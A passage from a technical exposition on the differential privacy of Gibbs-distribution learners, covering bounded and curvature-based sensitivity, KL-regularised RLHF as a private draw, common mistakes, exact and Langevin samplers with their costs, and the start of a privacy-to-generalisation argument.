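Ordinary cross-entropy has its largest gradients on the points that the network gets most badly wrong. The bounded version has almost no gradient there, so a network that starts out confidently wrong about some emails is slow to correct itself. With $L_{\max} = 4$, the bounded version also requires a higher temperature than the 0–1 loss, because $\beta$ can be only a quarter as large at the same $\varepsilon$. Raising $L_{\max}$ to 8 would lower the floor on $\psi(p)$ from 0.018 to 0.0003, but it would also double $\varepsilon$ at the same $\beta$.

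The generalisation argument requires only that $h$ be chosen privately, so an engineer can draw $h$ using the bounded cross-entropy and then bound its 0–1 error rather than its cross-entropy.

Statisticians have tried a similar repair. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference through β-Divergence One Posterior Sampling* (2023) replaces the log-loss in a Bayesian posterior with one derived from the β-divergence, a measure of distance between distributions that can keep the sensitivity finite. (That β has nothing to do with inverse temperature.)

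### Local entropy: a score that is itself an integral

Some scores are not averages of losses at all. Entropy-SGD, a training method for neural networks, looks for weights $w$ that sit in a broad region of low training error, on the theory that such weights generalise better. It maximises the local entropy

$$F(w; S) = \ln \int \exp\!\Bigl(-\tau L_S(w') - \tfrac{\tau\gamma}{2}\,\|w' - w\|^2\Bigr)\, dw'.$$

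The integral is large when many weights $w'$ near $w$ have low training error. The parameter $\gamma$ sets how near they must be, and $\tau$ is an inner inverse temperature.

To make the choice of $w$ private, Dziugaite and Roy consider an exact draw with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta F(w; S))$, where $\beta$ is a second, outer inverse temperature. The score is $-F$. They state its sensitivity and say that the proof mirrors McSherry and Talwar's, and the argument is indeed the one that bounds the normalising constant in the lemma. Replacing one data point changes $L_S(w')$ by at most $L_{\max}/n$ at every $w'$, so it multiplies the integrand by a factor between $e^{-\tau L_{\max}/n}$ and $e^{\tau L_{\max}/n}$. The integral changes by a factor in the same interval. Taking logarithms gives

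$$|F(w; S) - F(w; S')| \le \frac{\tau L_{\max}}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon = \frac{2\beta\tau L_{\max}}{n}.$$

For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Dziugaite and Roy set $L_{\max} = 4$, $\tau = \sqrt{n} \approx 245$ and $\beta = 1$. Then

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 245 \times 4}{60{,}000} \approx 0.0327.$$

The privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ depends on $\beta$ and $\tau$ only through their product, and it does not depend on the smoothing parameter $\gamma$. With $\beta = 1$, a draw by local entropy has the same $\varepsilon$ as a direct draw by training loss at inverse temperature $\tau$, so the smoothing does not weaken the privacy guarantee. The guarantee weakens as $\tau$ grows. Chaudhari and colleagues, who designed Entropy-SGD, used $\tau = 10^8$ on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training photographs. Even with the bounded loss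 and $\beta = 1$, that gives $\varepsilon = 16{,}000$.

Dziugaite and Roy suggest either a uniform measure over all weights or a normal distribution as the base measure, but only the normal distribution works with a bounded loss. A bounded loss gives $F$ a finite lower bound, so a uniform measure makes the normalising constant infinite, just as it does for a bounded score on the real line.

### Curvature in place of a bounded loss

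Sometimes an engineer wants to keep an unbounded loss. The standard example is logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. For an input $z$ and weights $\theta$, flipping the label changes the loss by exactly $|\theta \cdot z|$, which grows without limit as the weights grow, so the sensitivity is infinite. But if inputs have length at most 1, moving $\theta$ by one unit changes $|\theta \cdot z|$ by at most 1. If large weights are also very unlikely, the sampler will almost never draw weights for which the privacy loss is large.

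In 2016, Minami, Arai and colleagues, in *Differential Privacy without Sensitivity*, turned this idea into a theorem. It has three conditions:

1. For each data point, the loss is non-negative and convex in $\theta$, where $\theta$ ranges over all of $\mathbb{R}^d$.
2. The loss is $G$-Lipschitz, meaning that moving $\theta$ by a distance $t$ changes it by at most $Gt$.
3. The base measure has a density $\pi$ such that $-\ln \pi$ is $m$-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $m$ in every direction. A normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction has $m = 1/\sigma^2$.

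Their inverse temperature multiplies the sum of the losses, so it corresponds to $\lambda = \beta/n$. For neighbouring samples that differ in $x$ and $x'$, the privacy loss at $\theta$ is $-\lambda(\ell(\theta, x) - \ell(\theta, x'))$ plus a constant. As a function of $\theta$ it is $2\lambda G$-Lipschitz. The Gibbs distribution has at least the curvature of the base measure, because adding convex losses can never reduce curvature, whatever the data. A standard result, which Minami and colleagues derive from a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, then says that a Lipschitz function of a draw from such a distribution has tails no heavier than those of a normal variable. Here the standard deviation of that normal variable is

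$$s = \frac{2\lambda G}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The same inequality bounds the average privacy loss, the relative entropy between the two output distributions, by $s^2/2$. Together these facts show that the privacy loss exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$, and hence that the draw is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private, if $\varepsilon \le 1$ and

$$\lambda \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2G}\sqrt{\frac{m}{1 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}}.$$

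For a bounded loss the corresponding condition is $\lambda \le \varepsilon/(2L_{\max})$, so $G\sqrt{(1 + 2\ln(1/\delta))/m}$ takes the place of $L_{\max}$. With $G = 1$, a standard normal base measure and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, it equals 5.35, not much more than the $L_{\max} = 4$ of the bounded cross-entropy. At $\varepsilon = 1$ this allows $\lambda = 0.093$, or $\beta = 930$ with 10,000 emails. The privacy loss then changes by at most 0.187 for each unit that $\theta$ moves, and the draw has a standard deviation of at most 1 in any direction. A privacy loss of 1 is therefore more than five standard deviations from its mean.

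Pure privacy is impossible under these conditions because the privacy loss can be arbitrarily large at distant $\theta$. Curvature limits the probability of drawing a $\theta$ where the privacy loss is large, but it does not limit the privacy loss everywhere, as a bounded loss does.

Gopi, Lee and Liu (2022), in *Private Convex Optimization via Exponential Mechanism*, found the best possible version of this result. They add a term $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the average loss before exponentiating, which amounts to choosing a normal base measure, and call the result the regularised exponential mechanism. Suppose that the two exponents for neighbouring samples are both $m$-strongly convex and that their difference is $K$-Lipschitz. Then telling the two output distributions apart is at least as hard as telling a standard normal variable from one with its mean shifted by $s = K/\sqrt{m}$.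 For normal variables the smallest possible $\delta$ has an exact formula:

$$\delta(\varepsilon) = \Phi(a) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(a - s), \qquad a = \frac{s}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{s},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Nobody can improve on this bound in general, because two normal distributions with shifted means satisfy the conditions and attain it. In the logistic example with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, it raises the permitted $\lambda$ from 0.093 to about 0.118.

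The theorem also holds when $\theta$ is confined to a convex set, where any bound on the loss may be large. In a ball of radius 100, for example, the logistic loss has a range of about 100, so the pure-privacy lemma allows only $\lambda = 0.005$ at $\varepsilon = 1$, while the curvature argument still allows 0.118. In $d$ dimensions, Gopi and colleagues show that the regularised mechanism can achieve an expected training loss within order $\sqrt{d \ln(1/\delta)}/(\varepsilon n)$ of the minimum, whereas the best possible rate under pure privacy is of order $d/(\varepsilon n)$.

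Gopi and colleagues require only that the difference between two losses be Lipschitz, which admits some losses that Minami and colleagues exclude. For example, the squared loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$ for estimating a mean has unbounded slope, but the difference between the losses for $x$ and $x'$ is linear in $\theta$ with slope $x' - x$. If the data lie in an interval of length 1, that slope is at most 1 in absolute value. Each data point adds 1 to the curvature, so with $\lambda = 1$, a standard normal base measure and 10,000 data points, the shift is $s = 1/\sqrt{10{,}001} \approx 0.01$, which is very strong privacy.

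In logistic regression, the data do not help in this way, because the loss is almost straight wherever the classifier is confident. The only curvature that Zhou and Liu can guarantee over all data sets and all $\theta$ is therefore that of the base measure. At $\lambda = 1$, which gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, the shift is $s = 2$ for $G = m = 1$, and the guarantee does not improve with more data. *Rényi Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Posterior Sampling* (2017) gives bounds of the same kind in terms of Rényi divergences, a family that includes relative entropy. Zhou and Liu reduce that paper's bound for logistic regression by 75% when neighbouring data sets differ only in a label, since the privacy loss then has half the slope. This reduction does not apply to generalisation bounds, which require replacing the input as well.

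Neither theorem covers neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the weights and can cancel the curvature of the base measure. We also cannot combine the two approaches on an unbounded space, because a convex function on all of $\mathbb{R}^d$ that is bounded above must be constant. In practice, researchers use a bounded loss for neural networks and rely on curvature for linear models.

### A learned reward as the score

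Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's choices between pairs of responses. From these choices the developer fits a reward $r(x, a)$ for response $a$ to prompt $x$. The developer then looks for a policy, a rule for choosing responses at random, that maximises the expected reward minus $\eta$ times the relative entropy to the original model $\pi_0$. The optimal policy is

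$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto \pi_0(a \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, a)}{\eta}\right).$$

This is a Gibbs distribution over responses, with the original model as the base measure, $-r$ as the score and $1/\eta$ as the inverse temperature. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) therefore apply the lemma in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* and find that one sampled response is $2\Delta_r/\eta$-private, where $\Delta_r$ is the most that one record can change the reward of any response.

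Bounding $\Delta_r$ is the hard part because a learned reward is fitted to data, and a single comparison can change the fit a lot if few others constrain it. Zhang and colleagues assume a linear reward $r(x,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(x,a)$, with known features $\phi$ of length at most 1 and a parameter $\theta$ of length at most $b$. They fit $\theta$ by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference between the two rewards. They treat the prompts and responses as public, so neighbouring data sets differ in one preference label, a setting they call label privacy.

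Under these assumptions the sensitivity follows in three steps.

1. Let $v_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison $i$. Flipping label $i$ changes the gradient of the log-likelihood by exactly $v_i$, which has length at most 2.
2. The log-likelihood curves downwards at a rate of at least $\kappa/(2 + e^{2b} + e^{-2b})$ in every direction, where $\kappa$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\sum_i v_i v_i^{\top}$.
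3. The maximum therefore moves by at most $2(2 + e^{2b} + e^{-2b})/\kappa$. The features have length at most 1, so no reward changes by more than that.

The lemma then gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{4\,(2 + e^{2b} + e^{-2b})}{\eta\,\kappa}.$$

Zhang and colleagues state a smaller value, $2(1 + e^{2b})/(\eta\kappa)$. Their proof bounds the length of $v_i$ by 1, although their assumptions allow lengths up to 2, and it omits the factor of 2 that appears in their lemma. These errors change the constant but not the dependence on $\eta$ and $\kappa$.

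The quantity $\kappa$ measures how much information the comparisons give about the direction in feature space that they cover worst. If they cover $d$ directions evenly, $\kappa$ is of order $n/d$. With 100,000 comparisons, $\eta = 0.1$, $b = 1$ and $\kappa = n/d$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.38 for 100 features but 15.6 for 4,096 features, a realistic width for a language model's internal representation. Raising $b$ from 1 to 3 multiplies either value of $\varepsilon$ by 43. If no comparison gives any information about some direction, $\kappa$ is 0 and the bound is infinite.

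Zhang and colleagues partly address the problem of poorly covered responses by subtracting a penalty from those responses' rewards, so that the policy rarely picks them. An extension of the lemma then allows a large sensitivity for such responses, but requires a $\delta$ proportional to the probability of choosing one. The penalty depends on prompts and responses but not on labels, so it adds nothing to the sensitivity under label privacy.

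The guarantee covers one response to one prompt. At $\varepsilon = 0.38$ per response, the total privacy parameter for a thousand responses is 380, or about 50 with the sharper formula for repeated Gibbs draws and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The guarantee does not cover releasing the policy itself, for the same reason that the engineer cannot publish the list of 1,000 probabilities. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weaker notion of privacy than in earlier work on private RLHF, which adds noise during training and then allows unlimited sampling from the policy. They also assume that the policy is exactly optimal. If every response's log-probability is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of its optimal value, the privacy parameter rises by $2\hat\varepsilon$, but this condition would be hard to verify over all the responses a language model can produce.

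Label privacy is also too weak for the usual generalisation argument, which replaces a whole data point, not just its label. At best, label privacy supports a bound on how well a response would score against fresh labels for the same prompts and response pairs.

### Mistakes that invalidate the bound

A common mistake is to set the range of the loss from the data. Suppose an engineer divides every loss by the largest one in the sample, so that all losses lie between 0 and 1, and then reports $\varepsilon = 2\beta/n = 0.0744$. Before scaling, the largest loss is 4 and two classifiers have average losses of 0.5 and 0.6. At $\beta = 372$, the odds in favour of the better one are $e^{9.3}$, or about 11,000 to 1. Now someone replaces one email with an outlier on which both classifiers have a loss of 40. The unscaled averages hardly change, but the divisor is ten times as large, so the odds drop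 to $e^{0.93}$, or about 2.5 to 1. The worse classifier has become about 3,000 times as likely, although under the reported $\varepsilon$ its probability should rise by a factor of at most 1.077. Clipping losses at a percentile of the training losses has the same problem. The clipping level has to be chosen without using the training data, for example from an earlier data set.

Privacy can also fail if the base measure depends on the data. If an engineer discards every classifier with a training error above 20% before making the draw, a classifier with 2,001 mistakes on 10,000 emails has probability zero. Replacing one email can reduce its mistakes to 2,000 and make its probability positive, so the draw is not $\varepsilon$-differentially private for any finite $\varepsilon$. Centring a normal base measure on weights trained on the same sample fails too, even if one data point moves the centre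 only slightly, because the ratio of two normal densities with different centres is unbounded.

Estimating the sensitivity from the sample, for instance by swapping one training point for another and recording the largest change in the score, gives a lower bound on $\Delta$, but the lemma needs an upper bound. A trained network may have no training loss above 3, yet a mislabelled email could produce a loss of 12 at the same weights, and other weights could give a larger loss. In the generalisation argument, a fresh point from $\mathcal{D}$ replaces a training point, and the engineer has not measured that fresh point.

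The coverage $\kappa$ in RLHF raises the same problem less obviously. Under label privacy, we can compute $\kappa$ from the data set because all neighbours share the same prompts and responses, and therefore the same $\kappa$. If whole comparisons can change, $\kappa$ can change too, and some possible data sets have $\kappa = 0$. A generalisation bound for new prompts then requires a minimum curvature that does not depend on the data. For example, adding a fixed quadratic penalty when fitting the reward enforces such a minimum.

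## Drawing the sample, and what approximation costs

An engineer choosing among 1,000 classifiers can sample exactly from the Gibbs distribution, as the lemma requires, in a fraction of a second. Nobody knows how to do this for the weights of a neural network, so people run a random walk whose output is only approximately a Gibbs sample. The privacy of that output depends on how close its distribution is to the Gibbs distribution, and on how we measure closeness.

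### Exact draws from a finite list

The obvious method computes every Gibbs probability and picks a hypothesis with a uniform random number. Another method does not need the normalising constant. It adds independent noise to each $a_h = \ln P(h) - \beta L_S(h)$ and outputs the hypothesis with the largest sum. The noise must follow the standard Gumbel distribution, for which $\Pr[X < x] = \exp(-e^{-x})$, and can be generated as $-\ln(-\ln U)$, with $U$ uniform between 0 and 1.

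To see why the two methods agree, suppose $h$ wins with a noisy score of $u$. The density of that score is $e^{a_h - u}\exp(-e^{a_h - u})$, and each rival $j$ stays below $u$ with probability $\exp(-e^{a_j - u})$. Multiplying these together merges all the double exponentials into one. With $Z = \sum_j e^{a_j}$,

$$\Pr[h \text{ wins}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{a_h - u} \exp(-Z e^{-u})\, du = \frac{e^{a_h}}{Z},$$

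where the last step substitutes $v = Ze^{-u}$. This is the Gibbs probability of $h$.

In the email example, where each mistake changes the exponent by 0.0372, the sampler subtracts $1/0.0372 \approx 27$ times a Gumbel variable from each classifier's number of mistakes and picks the classifier with the lowest result. The noise has a standard deviation of about 34 mistakes. *One-shot DP Top-k mechanisms* (Durfee and Rogers, 2021) proves that, with the same noise, the classifiers with the $k$ lowest noisy counts have the same distribution as $k$ successive Gibbs draws in which each selected classifier is removed before the next draw.

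Both methods are exact only if the arithmetic is exact. *Implementing the Exponential Mechanism with Base-2 Differential Privacy* (Ilvento, 2019) showed that ordinary floating-point numbers can break the privacy guarantee. For example, a computer rounds very small weights to zero, so a hypothesis can have zero probability under one sample and positive probability under a neighbouring one, which violates differential privacy for every finite $\varepsilon$. Ilvento replaces powers of $e$ with powers of 2 and computes them exactly with a high-precision library, which adds little running time. Rounding matters less to an engineer who only wants a generalisation bound. If the engineer first subtracts the lowest training error from every training error, which leaves the distribution unchanged, rounding changes the probabilities by far less than one part in a billion.

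Exact draws are also possible for a single continuous parameter if its density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave. Adaptive rejection sampling covers the density with a curve made of exponential pieces, draws a point from the curve, and keeps it with probability equal to the density's height divided by the curve's height at that point. The method does not need the normalising constant. *Asymptotically Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed-Budget under Differential Privacy* (2026) recommends it for a private search for the best of several options, where the densities are one-dimensional.

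Rejection takes too long when there are many parameters. In *Tractable MCMC for Private Learning with Pure and Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2023) estimate that, for a smooth convex score, the computation needed for simple rejection from a normal distribution grows at least as fast as $e^{64(c-1)d}$. Here $d$ is the number of parameters and $c$ is the condition number, the ratio of the score's greatest curvature to its least. For ten parameters and $c = 1.1$, this expression equals $e^{64}$, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$.

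### Langevin sampling

Langevin sampling is gradient descent with added noise. If the base measure is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction, one step changes the weights $w_k$ to

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\left(\nabla L_S(w_k) + \frac{w_k}{\beta\sigma^2}\right) + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{\beta}}\;\xi_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi_k$ is a fresh vector of independent standard normal variables. The gradient pulls the weights towards low training error, the term $w_k/(\beta\sigma^2)$ pulls them towards the centre of the base measure, and the noise pushes them in random directions. With $\beta = 372$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the noise moves each weight by about 0.007 per step. If $\beta$ is a hundred times as large, the noise is a tenth as large, so the walk settles at lower training errors.

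Ganesh, Thakurta and Upadhyay (2023), in *Differentially Private Sampling from Rashomon Sets, and the Universality of Langevin Diffusion*, describe Langevin diffusion as the limit of noisy gradient descent as the step size shrinks to zero. Under mild conditions, the distribution of this continuous process converges to the Gibbs distribution. A computer must use a positive step size and stop after finitely many steps, and both restrictions introduce error.

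One parameter is enough to show the error from the step size. Suppose $L_S(w) = w^2/2$ and the base measure is uniform, so the Gibbs distribution is normal with variance $1/\beta$. Each step multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta$ and adds noise with variance $2\eta/\beta$. The variance $v$ therefore settles where $v = (1-\eta)^2 v + 2\eta/\beta$, which gives

$$v = \frac{1}{\beta\,(1 - \eta/2)}.$$

At $\eta = 0.1$ the variance is 5.3% too large, and running the walk for longer does not reduce this error. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) removes it by treating each step as a proposal and accepting it with a probability that keeps the Gibbs distribution stationary. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which people use for large networks, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of data. This saves time but adds a further error. All of these methods also need time for the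 influence of their starting point to fade.

### What closeness buys

Let $\mu_S$ be the distribution of the sampler's output on sample $S$, and let $G_S$ be the exact Gibbs distribution, which is $\varepsilon$-private. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set. If it is at most $\theta$ for every sample, then for neighbours $S, S'$ and any set $O$,

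$$\mu_S(O) \le G_S(O) + \theta \le e^{\varepsilon} G_{S'}(O) + \theta \le e^{\varepsilon}\bigl(\mu_{S'}(O) + \theta\bigr) + \theta.$$

The sampler is therefore $(\varepsilon, (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\theta)$-private. Lin and colleagues trace this result to *Privacy for Free* (2015), an early paper on the privacy of posterior samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.0744$, as in the email example, $\delta$ is about $2.08\,\theta$, so $\delta = 10^{-6}$ requires $\theta \approx 4.8 \times 10^{-7}$. As with sensitivity, the bound must hold for every possible sample, not only the one at hand.

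Bertazzi, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Differential privacy guarantees of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms*, also prove a converse. If the sampler is $(\varepsilon, \delta')$-private but the Gibbs distribution is not $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private for some $\delta > \delta'$, then the total variation distance between them exceeds $(\delta - \delta')/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$ on at least one data set. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta - \delta' = 0.1$, this is about 0.048. So when the loss is unbounded and the Gibbs distribution is not private, a sampler cannot be both private and accurate on every data set.

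Closeness in total variation does not guarantee pure privacy, however small $\theta$ is. Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2021), in *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions with Infinity-Distance Guarantees*, give an example with a uniform target on $[0, 1]$. The sampler puts probability 0.01 on an interval of width $0.01\,e^{-100}$ and spreads the rest almost evenly. The total variation distance is below 0.02, but the density in the narrow interval is $e^{100}$ times the target density. If the location of the interval depended on one data point, the output would occasionally reveal that point.

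Pure privacy requires a bound on the density ratio at every hypothesis. Suppose that the logarithm of $\mu_S(h)/g_S(h)$ lies between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$ for all $h$ and all $S$, where both are densities. Then

$$\mu_S(h) \le e^{\kappa} g_S(h) \le e^{\kappa + \varepsilon} g_{S'}(h) \le e^{2\kappa + \varepsilon} \mu_{S'}(h),$$

so the sampler is $(\varepsilon + 2\kappa)$-private. Mangoubi and Vishnoi call the smallest such $\kappa$ the infinity distance. In the email example, $\kappa = 0.01$ would raise $\varepsilon$ from 0.0744 to 0.0944.

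Many convergence results for Langevin sampling use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the output must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A small Wasserstein distance to the exact Gibbs distribution does not guarantee any privacy. For example, a program could make an exact Gibbs draw of one parameter, round it to ten decimal places and write the whole data set into the digits after that. This moves the draw by at most $10^{-10}$, but anyone can read the data from the output. As the number of decimal places before the hidden data increases, the output converges in distribution to an exact Gibbs sample, but every version still reveals the whole data set.

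Lin and colleagues show that extra noise can repair this if the Wasserstein guarantee is strong enough. They require a way to pair the sampler's output with an exact draw so that the absolute differences between their coordinates always sum to at most $r$. Adding independent Laplace noise of scale $2r/\varepsilon'$ to each coordinate then makes the output $(\varepsilon + \varepsilon')$-private. The exact draw contributes $\varepsilon$ to this total, and using noise to hide the discrepancy adds $\varepsilon'$. In the example with hidden digits, where $r = 10^{-10}$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.01$, the noise has scale $2 \times 10^{-8}$, which is enough to mask the hidden data.

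A generalisation bound needs less than this. For a loss between 0 and 1, the gap $L(h) - L_S(h)$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so replacing an exact draw with one within total variation $\theta$ changes the average gap by at most $2\theta$. A bound that fails with probability $\alpha$ for the exact draw fails with probability at most $\alpha + \theta$ for the approximate one. Here $\theta$ can even be an average over samples from $\mathcal{D}$ instead of a worst case. An engineer who cares only about generalisation can therefore prove a bound for the exact draw and correct it afterwards, without showing that the sampler is private. (Dziugaite and Roy make do with convergence in distribution, because they use the sample only to centre the prior of another bound.)

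### Running times for log-concave targets

If the loss is convex in the parameters, as in logistic regression, and the base measure is normal or uniform on a convex set, the Gibbs density is log-concave. It has no separate peaks where a random walk could get stuck, so theorists can prove bounds on the walk's running time.

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2014) contains an early sampler with a bound on the infinity distance. It walks on a grid whose cells are so small that the density hardly changes within any of them. Greater accuracy requires a finer grid, so the number of steps grows as $1/\kappa^2$.

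Mangoubi and Vishnoi avoid the grid. They start from any sampler that is accurate in total variation and do the following.

1. Draw a point from the sampler.
2. Add a random point from a tiny ball.
3. Stretch the result slightly away from the centre of the permitted region, which avoids trouble at the boundary.
4. If the new point lies in the region, output it with probability one half. Otherwise start again.

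The second step flattens narrow spikes like the one in the example. This works only if the total variation error $\theta$ is small compared with the probability that the target gives to a tiny ball, and that probability is exponentially small in the number of parameters. Such a small error is feasible because the running time of good samplers grows only with the logarithm of $1/\theta$. The final running time therefore grows with $\ln(1/\kappa)$ instead of $1/\kappa^2$. *Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions over Polytopes via a Soft-Threshold Dikin Walk* (2022) speeds up the underlying sampler for regions with flat faces.

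Lin and colleagues use the same trick with MALA. They derive a bound on the Wasserstein distance from a very small error in total variation, then add Laplace noise. The complete procedure, including a private first step that finds a small ball in which to sample, is $3\varepsilon$-private. It needs smooth, strongly convex losses, and its running time is nearly linear in $n$ when the condition number is moderate.

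Proximal samplers need the weakest assumptions. To sample uniformly from a convex region, a proximal sampler adds normal noise to the current point, then draws a second normal displacement repeatedly until the result lands back in the region. *Rényi-infinity constrained sampling with d^3 membership queries* (Kook and Zhang, 2024) analyses the uniform case, and *Sampling and Integration of Logconcave Functions by Algorithmic Diffusion* (Kook and Vempala, 2024) extends the method to every log-concave density, with no limit on its slope. The second paper's theorem bounds the ratio of the output density to the target only from above, and the algorithm may fail with a small probability. Pure privacy would also need a bound from below, since a region that the sampler never reaches under one data sample but can reach under its neighbour violates the definition. As stated, the theorem therefore gives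 approximate privacy, with a $\delta$ that can be made small with little extra computation.

The table omits constants and logarithms. The loss has slope at most $G$, the parameters lie in a ball of radius $R$, and $V = \beta G R$. For Mangoubi and Vishnoi, the region has $m$ flat faces. For Kook and Vempala, $\rho$ is the typical distance of a draw from the centre, divided by the radius of a ball that fits inside the bulk of the distribution.

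| Sampler | Condition on the loss | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* | convex, bounded slope | infinity distance $\kappa$ | $(d^{10} + d^6V^4)/\kappa^2$ steps |
| Mangoubi and Vishnoi | convex, bounded slope | infinity distance $\kappa$ | $m^2(d^3 + dV^2)(V + d)$ evaluations of $L_S$ |
| Lin and colleagues | smooth, strongly convex, bounded slope | pure privacy after added noise | $nd^2$ gradients of single losses |
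| Kook and Vempala | convex | density ratio bounded from above | $d^2\max(\rho^2, d)$ evaluations of $L_S$ |

For 100 parameters in a cube, with $V = 372$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the first formula gives about $10^{26}$ steps and the second about $3 \times 10^{14}$ evaluations, both too many to be practical. With 10,000 emails, the third gives $10^8$ gradients of single losses, or 10,000 passes through the data, which a laptop can manage if the constants the formula omits are not too large. In the second formula, the number of evaluations grows as $\beta^3$ once $V$ is large, so sampling takes much longer at lower temperatures.

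### Neural networks

Because a neural network's loss is not convex, its Gibbs distribution can have many peaks separated by regions of high loss. Kook and Vempala note that any sampler that moves in small steps has trouble crossing from one large part of such a distribution to another. The time a Langevin walk needs to cross a barrier grows roughly as the exponential of $\beta$ times the barrier's height. At $\beta = 372$, a barrier of 0.05 in training error contributes a factor of $e^{18.6}$, or about 100 million.

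*Local and Global Contraction Principles for MCMC Mixing* (2026) bounds the mixing time of a Langevin walk confined to a fixed region, assuming only that the score is smooth, not that it is convex. But a bound that holds for every smooth score can't be small, because some smooth scores have high barriers that the walk takes a long time to cross.

Maurer and colleagues worked out what the theory would demand of a real network. They wanted their sampler to be accurate enough to tell the Gibbs distribution at $\beta$ from the one at $2\beta$. The relative entropy between these two is at most $\beta$ times the average training error at $\beta$, so the sampler's own error has to be smaller than that. Combining this with known convergence guarantees for Langevin sampling, they arrived at the condition

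$$\frac{8\,\eta\, d\, C^2}{\alpha_{\mathrm{LS}}} < \mathbb{E}_{h \sim G_\beta}[L_S(h)].$$

Here $\alpha_{\mathrm{LS}}$ is the log-Sobolev constant, which controls how fast the diffusion converges, and $C$ is another constant of the problem. Nobody can estimate either for a real network. Suppose both equal 1. The training error is at most 1, so the smallest network in their experiments, with 392,500 weights, would need $\eta < 1/(8 \times 392{,}500) \approx 3 \times 10^{-7}$. A walk would need about 31 million steps of that size to cover what 1,000 steps of size 0.01 would cover. Maurer and colleagues conclude that safe step sizes are impossible in practice.

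Privacy also requires a closer approximation than telling $\beta$ from $2\beta$ does. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the relative entropy. Guaranteeing $\theta = 4.8 \times 10^{-7}$ this way would require a relative entropy below $5 \times 10^{-13}$, whereas the limit in the calculation above can be as high as $\beta$. Maurer and colleagues know of no process with a useful bound on the infinity distance.

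### Privacy from the noise in each step

A Langevin walk can be private even if it never gets near the Gibbs distribution. If each loss has a gradient of norm at most $G$, replacing one data point changes the average gradient by at most $2G/n$, and the noise in each step partly hides a change of that size. Ganesh and colleagues prove, without assuming convexity, that the entire path of Langevin diffusion is private. They need convexity only to show that the path ends near the Gibbs distribution.

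The privacy cost of the path grows with its length. Foulds, Geumlek and colleagues (2016), in *On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis*, make the same point about samplers that redraw one variable at a time: unless the sampler has converged, every update has to be paid for. For $k$ steps of SGLD with batches of $b$ data points, Bertazzi and colleagues show that the path is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private with

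$$\varepsilon = C_k + \sqrt{C_k \ln(1/\delta)}, \qquad C_k = \frac{4\beta G^2 k \eta}{b^2}.$$

With $G = 1$, $\beta = 372$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and 100,000 steps of size 0.01, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.47 if every step uses all 10,000 emails. With batches of 100, it is about 194, because the formula doesn't account for most batches leaving out the replaced email. Bertazzi and colleagues say a sharper analysis could use this fact.

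Bertazzi and colleagues also give a privacy bound for the final weights alone that does not grow with the number of steps. It requires each loss to be the sum of a possibly non-convex part with a bounded gradient and a strongly convex part that does not depend on the data. With a gradient bound of 1 and the penalty $\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$ as the convex part, the bound at $\beta = 372$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$ is $\varepsilon \approx 2{,}700$ for any number of emails, even with very small steps. If the first part is also convex, the curvature theorem of Gopi and colleagues gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.012 for an exact draw with 10,000 emails. Most of the difference probably comes from the method of proof. How the sample size affects the privacy of the final weights without convexity is an open problem.

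For neural networks, the path bound with large batches is the most useful of these guarantees. A generalisation bound based on it applies to the weights that the walk outputs, so there is no need to compare them with a Gibbs sample. But the gradient limit $G$ has to hold for every data point and all weights, which in practice means clipping long gradients. A walk with clipped gradients generally no longer converges to the Gibbs distribution, even with tiny steps. Other researchers bound the generalisation gap along a Langevin path without using privacy.

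The engineer also has to fix the number of steps in advance. Maurer and colleagues know of no sufficient test for convergence, and they end their walks when a running average of the training loss stops falling. That is reasonable in an experiment, but this rule uses the training data again, and the privacy calculation for a fixed number of steps does not cover that use.

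## From privacy to a bound on the average generalisation gap

An $\varepsilon$-private learner has an average generalisation gap of at most $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$, for any data distribution and any number of hypotheses. The average, written $\mathbb{E}$ below, is over both the random sample and the learner's random draw. For a Gibbs learner the bound improves to $\varepsilon/4$, and information-theoretic analyses of Gibbs learners give the same constant.

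### The swap argument

Let $z'$ be a fresh draw from $\mathcal{D}$, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample $S$ with $z'$ in place of $z_i$. The learner $\mathcal{A}$ is $\varepsilon$-private and the loss lies between 0 and 1.

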